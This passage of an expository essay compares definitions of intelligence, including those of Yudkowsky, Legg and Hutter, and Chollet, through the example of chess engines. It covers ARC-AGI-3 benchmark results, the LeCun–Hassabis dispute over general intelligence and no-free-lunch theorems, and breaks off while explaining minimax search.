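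Yudkowsky replied that the alternating digits are easy only for someone who sees the pattern. A searcher who had to try strings at random and was told only "right" or "wrong" would find them harder to produce than the song. To explain why the song impresses us more, he would add facts about how people search. This reply is consistent, but it means that bits measure how rare a good outcome is, not how hard it is to find. An obvious checkmate and a deep sacrifice can therefore both be worth 5 bits.

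Solved games raise a similar problem. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested that climbing a single hill takes a less powerful optimiser than finding the highest of many peaks, even when a random choice would be equally likely to hit either target. Yudkowsky replied that this was a judgment about effort, which depends on who is searching. To him, the reader's argument seemed to imply that draughts requires no optimisation power, because a program could now play it provably correctly, as automatically as water runs downhill. Another reader rejected that conclusion, arguing that a problem can have a known solution and still require optimisation to produce it.

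Yudkowsky's formula gives a move the same score however the player finds it. If one of eight legal moves holds a draw and the other seven lose, finding it scores 3 bits, whether the player searches for it, remembers it or looks it up. But Yudkowsky also says that it is useful to describe a system as an optimiser only when we can predict its result but not its individual steps. If a coin always comes up heads, we gain nothing by saying that it wants to. Solved games come close to failing this test. Someone who had the full solution to draughts, and knew how a perfect draughts program chose between equally good moves, could predict every move and would have no need to call the program an optimiser, even though its moves would still score the same number of bits.

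Chess engines can look up the result of any ending with seven or fewer pieces in tables that other programs computed in advance. Each lookup takes almost no computation, so an engine that uses the tables seems very efficient unless we include the enormous calculation that produced them. Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes Deep Blue's programmers, who did their work once, from the machine, which had to optimise each game separately. It is also unclear how to count a grandmaster's years of study, because the definition has no rule for dividing earlier work among the games that benefit from it.

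### What counts as a domain

Breadth is the part of the definition that most clearly separates people from chess engines, but Yudkowsky does not explain how to tell where one domain ends and another begins. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* thought he had also neglected how much control different domains allow. Nobody can influence the outcome of a fair game of roulette, players can influence blackjack slightly, and skill matters a great deal in chess. A system might therefore get a low score because its domain allowed little control over the outcome.

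The number of domains also depends on how finely they are divided. Chess could be one domain, or its openings, endings and each of the variants that CCRL rates could count separately. Stockfish plays well in all of them, so it would begin to look like a general system if the division were fine enough. Domains could also be defined so broadly that people would have only one. Yudkowsky came close to saying this in 2008, when he described the human domain as something like fairly simple processes in an orderly universe.

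We can compare a person with a chess engine without deciding how to divide tasks into domains. A person can attempt everything the engine can do, though usually less well, and many things it cannot do at all. Comparing two programs would be much harder if one played chess and Go and the other translated French and predicted the weather. We would then have to decide how many domains each program covered, and the definition would be little help with that.

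The boundary of a domain also affects who wins. One of Yudkowsky's criteria rules out measuring intelligence by chess skill alone. He argues that in real life, taking the opponent's queen off the board or shooting the opponent would be creative rather than illegal, and that a definition of intelligence should give credit for such shortcuts. He once remarked that Kasparov, if free to use any means against Deep Blue, could have kicked the computer off the table. Deep Blue could not have foreseen or resisted this because it represented only the game. The rules of chess prevent people from using most of their abilities, which is part of what makes chess a fair contest between a person and an engine.

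### What the definition implies for a chess engine

By Yudkowsky's definition, a chess engine has great optimisation power in one domain and none in any other. He does not say whether that makes it slightly intelligent or not intelligent at all, because he has no rule for trading power against breadth. In a 2008 comment, he said he did not directly equate intelligence with some number of bits in an arbitrary domain. He also wanted a definition that would not give a very high score to anything that couldn't build a wooden wagon "even if it wanted to, and had hands". Stockfish would fail this test even with a robot arm attached, because it could not work out how to build a wagon.

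A stronger engine would be no closer to meeting Yudkowsky's cross-domain requirement. Another 400 rating points would give it about three more bits of optimisation against the same baseline, but all of them would be in chess. His view therefore fits the history of Deep Blue and its successors, since chess programs could keep improving forever without becoming general. But his definition describes the engines and did not predict what they would be like, so it would have fit a different history too. If the first program to beat Kasparov had also been able to discuss poetry, Yudkowsky could have called it a powerful optimiser with more breadth.

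He has also become more cautious about this definition. In 2008 he claimed that efficient cross-domain optimisation was both the necessary and the sufficient meaning of "intelligence". By 2013 he described it as a notion he "usually" used. He wrote that he had invented it for his work on machine intelligence, and that it might not suit the question he was then asking about how fast a machine could improve itself.

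He compared himself to an early scientist who asks why fire is hot and is told to define fire. The scientist would be wiser to point at the bright, hot stuff coming out of the sticks. Defining fire as the release of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed in, would build a theory into the question. He suggested similarly thinking of intelligence as the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" that can play chess, price bonds, persuade people to buy them, invent guns and figure out gravity, whereas a chess engine can only play chess.

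## Measuring intelligence over all environments or by speed of learning

Yudkowsky's definition has no rule for counting domains or for weighing great skill in one against modest skill in many. A year before his blog posts, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a formula that does both. It includes every environment that a computer could simulate and gives the simpler ones more weight. François Chollet, another AI researcher, later argued that we should measure how efficiently a system acquires skill instead of adding up the skill itself.

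### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, up to a total of 1 in each environment. In chess, the actions are moves, the observations are the opponent's replies, and the reward could come with checkmate. Their formula is:

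intelligence = sum over all computable environments of 2^(−K) × expected reward

K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each additional bit of K halves an environment's weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An intelligent agent has to make guesses like this all the time, and the weights are meant to reward it, on average, for choosing the simpler explanation.

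A toy version of the sum needs only three environments. In the first, the agent has two buttons and gets a reward whenever it presses a different one from last time. In the second, it can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and get a larger one on the way down. The third is chess. Legg and Hutter use the first two as examples. The values of K and the rewards below are invented.

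| Environment | K | Weight | Chess engine's reward | All-rounder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Slide | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.1 |

The engine plays perfect chess but cannot act in the other two environments, so its total is 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The all-rounder gets 0.15 from the buttons, 0.031 from the slide and 0.0001 from chess, for a total of about 0.181. It is poor at chess and mediocre in the other two environments, but its total is about 186 times the engine's.

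Legg and Hutter come to the same conclusion about Deep Blue. They rank it below a very basic learner because Deep Blue would miss even trivial patterns in the simplest environments. The learner keeps a table of what it has observed, what it did next and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it repeats the action with the best record, and otherwise it picks one at random. Legg and Hutter also point out that Kasparov would still be formidable if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

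However, the engine's narrowness only partly explains its low total. A program that only alternates between the two buttons would score 0.25 in the toy sum, more than either the engine or the all-rounder. The full sum has infinitely many environments, and a good learner would earn rewards in far more of them than this program would, but chess would also count for much less than it does in the table. If the shortest description of chess took 300 bits, its weight would be less than one in 10^90, and the difference in score between a beginner and Stockfish would be far too small to notice. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the general objection that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a K of 100 or less, even though almost all environments have a K above 100.

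Legg and Hutter are not sure that people would score well. Much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory information, and they think some learning algorithms might do better than people in abstract environments.

### Whether anyone can use the formula

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out the full sum. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. Mathematicians similarly define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although no one can check a sequence for every possible regularity. In practice they run many checks and accept that they may have missed a pattern.

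Legg and Veness built a test of this kind in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They generated environments by stringing together random symbols in BF, a programming language with only eight commands, plus one they added that writes a random symbol. Short programs come up by chance more often than long ones, so the sample favours simple environments without the need to calculate K. They also ran each program a second time with the sign of every reward reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

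A chess engine would average zero too, even if one of the random programs happened to be chess. An ordinary engine does not adjust its play to the rewards it receives, so it would play to win both in the normal version and in the reversed one, where winning is punished, and the two results would cancel out. A person would notice the reversal after a few games and start trying to lose.

A more serious objection is that K depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the "reference machine". Chess has a long description in most languages, but someone could design a language in which a single short command means "chess". If we swap the values of K for chess and the two buttons in the toy sum, the engine gets 0.25 and the all-rounder gets about 0.057.

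Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that any program can score as close to the maximum as anyone likes if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. They add an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does what the chosen program would do, but gives no more reward once the agent does anything else. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. The proof works even for a program that does nothing, and it would also work for Stockfish. They conclude that scores on the measure are "entirely subjective".

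Legg and Hutter saw a milder version of the problem in 2007. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and expected that switching between these would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. One proposal was to require that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard. Legg and Veness suggest a machine that resembles the real world, so that each problem's weight would reflect how often it comes up in practice. This would fit most people's idea of intelligence better, but the machine would be far harder to build. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes measuring decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for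 the weights.

Unless the machine was designed around chess, chess will have a longer description on it than the two buttons, so the chess engine will still rank near the bottom. The choice of machine matters much more when comparing two broad systems with different strengths.

Legg and Hutter also deliberately left computing resources out of the formula. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person for having a smaller brain. Muehlhauser takes the opposite view, that we should divide by resources. Legg and Hutter would even accept an impossibly large table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it did well in enough environments. But speed of learning does affect their score, because a slow learner misses rewards while it works out what to do.

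### Chollet's measure

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill. That efficiency depends on how much the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed, how wide a range of tasks it can learn and how far those tasks differ from what it has met before.

Suppose two programs reach a rating of 1500 at a new board game, one after 50 games and the other after 500,000. Chollet would consider the first program much more intelligent, unless its programmers had already given it the strategy for a very similar game.

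He argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they want if they have unlimited prior knowledge or training data to put into it. The builders of a chess program can add more chess knowledge or let it learn from more games. In the extreme case, they could store the best move for every position, and the program would play perfectly without learning anything. We can therefore learn little from a chess rating about how a program would handle a task its builders hadn't prepared it for.

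The same rating is some evidence of intelligence in a person, because people have to learn chess with their general abilities. Chollet uses this to answer McCorduck's complaint about moving goalposts, which in his view confuses the process of intelligence with its product. The intelligence that went into making the chess program was the programmers'. He concludes that a machine can demonstrate intelligence only through skill at learning a broad range of new tasks.

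If intelligence is measured by speed of learning, an ordinary chess engine scores zero, since it plays its thousandth game no better than its first. A program that teaches itself chess would score higher, but not by much if it needed millions of games to learn one task.

Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter mainly about what a measure of intelligence is for. The source of a system's skill is irrelevant if we want to know what it can do now, but matters a great deal if we want to know how it will handle something new, because skill that came from preparation may be useless on tasks the system wasn't prepared for.

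The weakness of Chollet's measure is that prior knowledge and experience are very hard to quantify. A grandmaster has years of study and a brain shaped by evolution, and a language model has trained on an enormous amount of text. Chollet's practical solution was to invent puzzles that are new to everyone and require only basic knowledge that people share, such as the fact that objects persist and can collide. Each puzzle in his first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second.

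Even a high score on this test may not show intelligence. After OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5 per cent, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether o3 was intelligent or the test was a poor measure of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, now believes that the newest models have trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. In the foundation's testing, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned the code or the test.

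### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's latest test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and has at most five keys, an undo and a way to select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoid letters, numbers and familiar symbols. They also check that no two games are too alike. Two games are too alike if one program could solve both and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined.

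The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. For each level, the foundation divides the human number of actions by the system's and squares the result, and later levels count for more. If a typical successful person needs 10 actions and the system needs 100, the system gets (10/100)^2, or 1 per cent, for that level.

The test counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. If chess were scored this way, none of Deep Blue's searching would have counted. The test therefore measures how much experience a system needs, as Chollet wanted, but not how much computation.

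The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept those that at least two of them had completed, so the figure does not mean that everyone can solve them all.

When the test came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result, at 0.50 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20 per cent and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10 per cent. The foundation stops a run at five times the human number of actions, so a model gets at least 4 per cent for any level it finishes. Opus 4.6 therefore finished at most an eighth of the levels, counted by weight, and its score was low mainly because it failed to solve levels, not because it solved them slowly.

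Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for the same new model using two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can remember from one turn to the next. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work.

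| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra, with its reasoning effort set to none on the Provider Adapter, beat its best Standard score by 34 points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which improved once it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. TNW also warns against a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still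 eight times as high.

The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, since they all play under the same conditions. There is a good case for using the Provider Adapter score to compare a model with a person, because the people in the study did not forget their reasoning after every move. The Provider Adapter also gives the model no advice about the games, unlike some harnesses that researchers had built for ARC-AGI-3. One of those harnesses raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks a future general system should be able to manage with the Standard harness.

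With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could complete the games. People are still much cheaper. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the human players received about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

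By Chollet's standard, this is far better evidence of general ability than any chess rating, because the games were private and differed from the public examples. It is not conclusive, because a developer could train a model on thousands of invented games in the same format. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper acknowledges that this could raise scores without improving performance on anything else. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the real world is more complex and open-ended than the games, which have fixed rules and definite goals.

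### A grid instead of one number

Another option is to report skill and breadth separately instead of combining them in a single number. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind, does this with a grid that shows how well a system performs on one side and whether it is narrow or general on the other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise the performance levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Below these is "Emerging", where the grid put the general systems of around 2024.

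Today's chess engines are Superhuman and Narrow. This classification describes them better than either a chess rating or Legg and Hutter's sum, because it keeps strength and narrowness separate instead of combining them into a total. It also doesn't require deciding how many rating points would make up for being unable to play draughts. An engine that gained another 400 points would still be classified as Superhuman and Narrow.

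Many systems can't be ranked against each other on the grid. Deciding whether a Superhuman Narrow system is more or less intelligent than an Emerging General one, for example, requires bringing back some kind of weights. The grid also rates what a system can do, not how it came to do it, so Chollet's objection about buying skill still applies to the narrow column. The general column partly answers that objection because a general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, according to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which reproduces the grid.

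Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that two columns are too few. A program that plays chess, Go and draughts is broader than Stockfish, but both would count as narrow. They propose five levels of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes these levels as depending on the number and diversity of tasks a system masters. This is more informative, but it brings back the problem of deciding when two tasks are different enough to count separately.

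Google DeepMind has since moved towards a more detailed profile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists human cognitive abilities that a general system should match and proposes comparing systems with people on these abilities. Chess engines would be hard to place on such a list, because Stockfish works out the consequences of a move better than any person, which looks like excellent reasoning, but it can do this only in chess.

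## The view that no intelligence is general

Google DeepMind uses people as the standard for a general system in its list of abilities. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks this is a mistake because human intelligence is not general. He often uses chess as evidence. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he calls human intelligence "very specialized" and says that if it were general, nobody could buy "a $30 gadget that beats you at chess". He thinks evolution gave people the abilities they needed to survive, and that these only look general to the people who have them.

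### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Fast Company's *Yann LeCun calls BS on “artificial general intelligence”* reported LeCun's argument that people are good at some physical tasks and very good at dealing with each other, but lose to computers at chess and to calculators at arithmetic. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him saying on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said of human chess, "We suck", and explained that people can't explore possible moves quickly enough and don't have the memory to keep track of them.

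Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X the same month that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He compared the brain to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. He also used chess to support his own view, arguing that although Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, people invented the game, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

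The comparison with a Turing machine proves very little. A phone can also run any program that fits in its memory, and nobody thinks this makes the chess engine on it general. In principle, a person could match Deep Blue by working through its program with pencil and paper, but at the speeds Moravec estimated for each, the person would need more than 95,000 years to do one second of the machine's computation.

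Hassabis's point about invention is stronger. Inventing a game is a very different task from playing one, and a chess engine can't do it. But science and aircraft took many people many generations to develop, so they are better evidence of what people can do together than of what one brain can do.

### Why the position paper calls human generality circular

Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, one of them LeCun, set out the view at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They think people mean two different things when they call human intelligence general. Some mean that an ordinary educated person can do a wide range of things, such as making complex plans, moving around, handling objects and thinking abstractly. Others mean that human intelligence can specialise in any task, such as medicine, plumbing or chess.

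The paper calls both claims circular because their supporters define generality in human terms and then use people as the model of it. If we list the tasks people can do and call that list general, people are bound to qualify as general.

People who think no intelligence is general, including that of ordinary people, suggest asking an educated adult to play chess like a grandmaster or compose a symphony like Beethoven. But this changes the question from how many things people can do to how well they do them. Someone who plays chess badly can still play it, while Stockfish can't compose a symphony at all.

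One argument against the claim that people can specialise in anything is that even Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Many people consider him the best player ever, so he shows how far humans can adapt to the game. Yet writing a program that plays much better is no longer particularly difficult. On this view, people in general are bad at chess.

This is true, but ratings only compare players with each other, and we can't measure Carlsen or Stockfish against perfect play until someone solves chess. If losing to something stronger made a player bad at chess, every version of Stockfish would become bad when the next one came out.

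Chess also fits poorly with the paper's account of evolution, in which people are excellent at adapting to tasks that mattered for survival but cannot reach a high level at many others. Chess played no part in our ancestors' survival, yet children learn it, and the best adults stayed ahead of every machine until the 1990s. That looks more like a broad ability to learn than a narrow adaptation. The paper's example of echolocation is more convincing, because bats navigate by it and people can barely do it.

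### Adaptability as the goal

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead of artificial general intelligence. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills, so an ordinary chess engine would score zero, as it does on Chollet's measure. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they object to calling such intelligence general and to using people as the benchmark.

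They also require a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They argue that Legg and Hutter's formula is not feasible because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. They consider Chollet's definition inconsistent because he admits that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". They reject OpenAI's goal of outperforming people at most economically valuable work because testing it would mean checking an ever-growing list of tasks.

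Their own definition is hard to assess too. It covers tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", which they leave undefined, though they mention economic value and agreement within society as possible criteria. Even among ordinary human tasks, we can't rank programs by speed of learning alone. If one program learns ten board games in an hour and another learns French in a month, we have to decide how much each skill counts before we can say which is more adaptable. Legg and Hutter had to choose weights for the same reason.

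A machine that met the definition would also handle a wider range of tasks than any person can. Most people would call it general, even if it trained a new specialized system for each task.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun and his co-authors also cite a mathematical result. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that a search method that does better than others on one class of problems must do correspondingly worse on the rest. No search method beats another, or random choice, when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

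A small invented example shows why. Three boxes stand in a row, and each either holds a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. A player opens the left box first and may then open one other. One strategy is to stay close after finding a prize, by opening the middle box, and to move away after finding nothing, by opening the right one. The opposite strategy reverses these choices. The table gives the total number of prizes each strategy finds.

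| Arrangements | Stay close after a prize | Move away after a prize |
|---|---|---|
| The six in which full and empty boxes don't alternate | 7 | 5 |
| The two in which they alternate | 1 | 3 |
| All eight | 8 | 8 |

Staying close works better when prizes are clustered, but the two alternating arrangements cancel out this advantage. The totals have to be equal because, whatever the left box holds, each of the other boxes is full in exactly half of the remaining arrangements. When every arrangement counts equally, the player learns nothing about the unopened boxes from the open one.

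Wolpert, who helped prove the theorem, gives a stranger example in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). Averaged over all possible landscapes, always going uphill is as good a way to find the lowest point as always going downhill. A similar theorem applies to learning from examples. If every possible pattern of answers to yes-or-no questions counts equally, every learner gets 50 per cent right on average on examples it hasn't seen.

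LeCun takes this to mean that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, so none can be completely general. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them.

### Whether real problems are like all possible problems

The usual reply is that nobody has to solve all possible problems. The problems people meet have a lot of structure, and a method that exploits it can do well on many of them. In the example with the boxes, a player in a world where prizes cluster would do better by searching nearby after finding one, and would never face the worlds where this strategy does worse.

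Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that search methods perform equally well across a set of equally likely problems only if shuffling the scores among the options always produces another problem in the set. The six arrangements in the first row of the table don't meet this condition. If the prizes are in the left and middle boxes, moving the one in the middle box to the right box produces an alternating arrangement, which is outside the set. Igel and Toussaint think the classes of problem that matter in practice are unlikely to meet the condition either.

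Chess looks structured. If someone shuffled the results of all chess positions at random, a player who was a queen ahead would be no more likely to win than one a queen behind, and neither an evaluation function nor a grandmaster's experience would help.

There is also evidence that different kinds of real problems share some structure. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on links, rearranged them as images and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The networks learned patterns that also held for new data. The researchers also found that language models are more likely to generate simple sequences than complicated ones, even before any training. They conclude that a single flexible learner with a bias toward simple answers can solve a wide range of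 problems. Learning something about every subject falls far short of matching a specialist in each, but it counts against the idea that every task needs its own kind of system.

This weakens LeCun's argument from evolution. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) describes evolution as a kind of search that almost certainly exploits structure in the problems it solves. If that structure runs through much of the world, a brain that evolved for survival could also be good at many tasks unrelated to survival.

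David Wolpert assumes that all problems are equally likely as a mathematical tool for comparing methods, not as a claim about the real world. How well a method works depends on how well it fits the problems it is used on. But he warns that even if some problems are more likely than others, we need to know which ones before we can tell which method to use.

In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter assume a weighting that favors simpler problems, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, and show that some learning methods are then better than others on average. Wolpert replies that this is consistent with his no-free-lunch theorem, because the advantage comes from the weights they chose.

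The advantage can also be small. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) shows that some problems are simple to describe but hard to search. For example, the right combination for a lock with 1,000 possibilities takes only about ten bits to specify, but someone who doesn't know it will need about 500 tries on average, however clever they are. The paper nevertheless concludes that we shouldn't be too pessimistic about this in practice.

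The theorem therefore rules out a system that is best at everything, but it gives no reason to think that people are as narrow as chess engines. The argument about energy doesn't either, because it is strongest when tasks have nothing in common. If tasks share structure, learning one can make another easier to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that training on several tasks can also make a system worse at each of them. They doubt that one AI could match two specialists at folding proteins and folding laundry. They may be right, but an AI that came second at both jobs would still cover more domains than either specialist.

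### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that all intelligent systems can be ranked on a single scale. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many different goals in many different environments. Systems can have this ability to different degrees, but there are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and every way of weighting them is arbitrary. If one formula gave a system an intelligence of 3.56, an equally reasonable one could give a very different number.

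On this view, a chess engine and a person cannot be ranked overall, because the engine is far better at chess and far worse at almost everything else, and we have no neutral way to add these up. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems in general to be "strange", combining superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns not found in people. Such a system might show remarkable insight in a subject and then make a mistake in it that few people would make. We therefore cannot conclude from an obvious mistake that a system lacks general intelligence, or from a high IQ test score that it has broad abilities.

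They are also sceptical of using people as the standard. Human plans fail almost at once in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and people can't sense electric fields in water. Faulting a self-driving car for playing chess badly might be as unfair as a dolphin faulting people for swimming badly. But the authors grant that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

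That concession fits their view. If one system can do nearly everything another can and much more, we can call it broader without giving either a score. A person and Stockfish are easy to compare this way, but a person and a language model may not be, because each can do many things that the other can't. Yudkowsky's partial ordering similarly ranked some systems and left others unranked.

### What the view denies

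"No intelligence is general" could mean that no system covers every domain, or that no system covers more domains than another. The first claim is almost certainly true, and Hassabis conceded much of it by accepting that finite systems have to specialise. The second is false, since anyone who can play both chess and draughts covers more domains than an engine that can play only chess.

LeCun and his co-authors don't make the second claim. They write that people can do, or quickly learn, a wide range of things, and they want AI systems that can learn a wide range of tasks. LeCun also told Manyika that machines will one day match people in all domains, and that his disagreement is with the word "general". If a system is general when it can perform, or learn to perform, in many different domains, then people are general even though they don't cover every domain.

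The chess example supports LeCun's view only if "general" means being the best at everything. It shows that human performance at one task is well below what is possible, which is a reason not to treat human level as a natural limit. But strength and breadth are separate, as on the *Levels of AGI* grid, so a person can lose at chess to a $30 gadget and still have broad abilities.

### The questions that divide the views

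Much of the dispute is therefore about definitions, but the views also lead to different predictions, four of which can be tested with chess.

LeCun attributes human weakness at chess to slow search and limited memory. If that is the whole explanation, engines win through computing power that people lack, and we learn little about judgment from their victories. His explanation is incomplete if engines also evaluate positions better than people do, even without looking far ahead. We would then have to ask whether any of that judgment could be useful outside chess, as people expected before Deep Blue.

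If human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities, getting better at chess should do little for a person's mathematics or planning. If chess practice helped substantially with either, that would suggest that these tasks draw on a shared ability that practice can improve. But a lack of transfer would not show that people are narrow, because a person could still learn many subjects separately. For machines, the question is whether training on one task makes the next one easier or harder to learn.

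Goldfeder and colleagues expect a specialist to beat a generalist with the same resources. A language model that played as well as Stockfish without using far more computation would be strong evidence against this view. A model that played reasonably well but lost to Stockfish would be consistent with both their argument and Hassabis's. He claims that general systems can learn almost anything, not that they will be the best at it.

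Matches between human-engine teams and the same engines playing alone can test whether people add anything to a stronger machine. A person might notice that an engine has misjudged a position, or steer the game towards positions the engine plays well, as Kasparov steered towards positions Deep Blue played badly in 1996. If the teams win, broad human abilities are useful even within one narrow domain. If they don't, a narrow system can become so strong at its own task that a person with much broader abilities can add nothing.

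## Why chess engines outplay people

LeCun thinks chess engines beat people because people search slowly and can't keep track of the positions they have looked at. This largely describes the difference between Kasparov and Deep Blue, but it explains less about some recent programs, which play fast chess at grandmaster level while examining fewer positions than a grandmaster probably does.

### Features of chess that help a machine

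The rules of chess are fixed and, as Regan notes, fit on a postcard. Both players can see the whole position, unlike in bridge or poker, and moves don't depend on dice, as they do in backgammon. A program given the rules can therefore work out exactly what the board will look like after any sequence of moves. Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so the program always gets a clear result to learn from. It can also play millions of practice games, because losing one uses only computing time.

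No computer can work out chess completely. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on machine learning in games, puts the number of possible positions at about 10^47. The tables of perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces already take up 140 terabytes.

Even an ending with only four pieces can be too difficult for an expert. Players used to believe that a rook defending against a queen had to stay close to its own king. Ken Thompson had a computer work out every position of this ending and found that the rook could often move away from its king and delay defeat for up to 31 moves. In 1978 he challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win the ending against the computer within the 50 moves the rules allow. Browne failed, but after studying the ending at length he tried again and captured the rook on move 50.

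### Minimax search and alpha-beta pruning

With more pieces on the board, an engine has to look some moves ahead and then estimate how good the resulting positions are. The basic method is minimax, which assumes that each side will choose the move that is best for it. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The evaluation function scores the nine resulting positions in pawns, with higher scores better for White. The scores below are invented.

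| White's move | Black's reply 1 | Black's reply 2 | Black's reply 3 | What White can count on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Move B could lead to the best position for White, but Black would choose the reply that leaves White with a score of only 2. Move A guarantees 3, so White should play it. In a deeper search, the engine repeats this at every level, taking the lowest score on Black's turns and the highest on White's.

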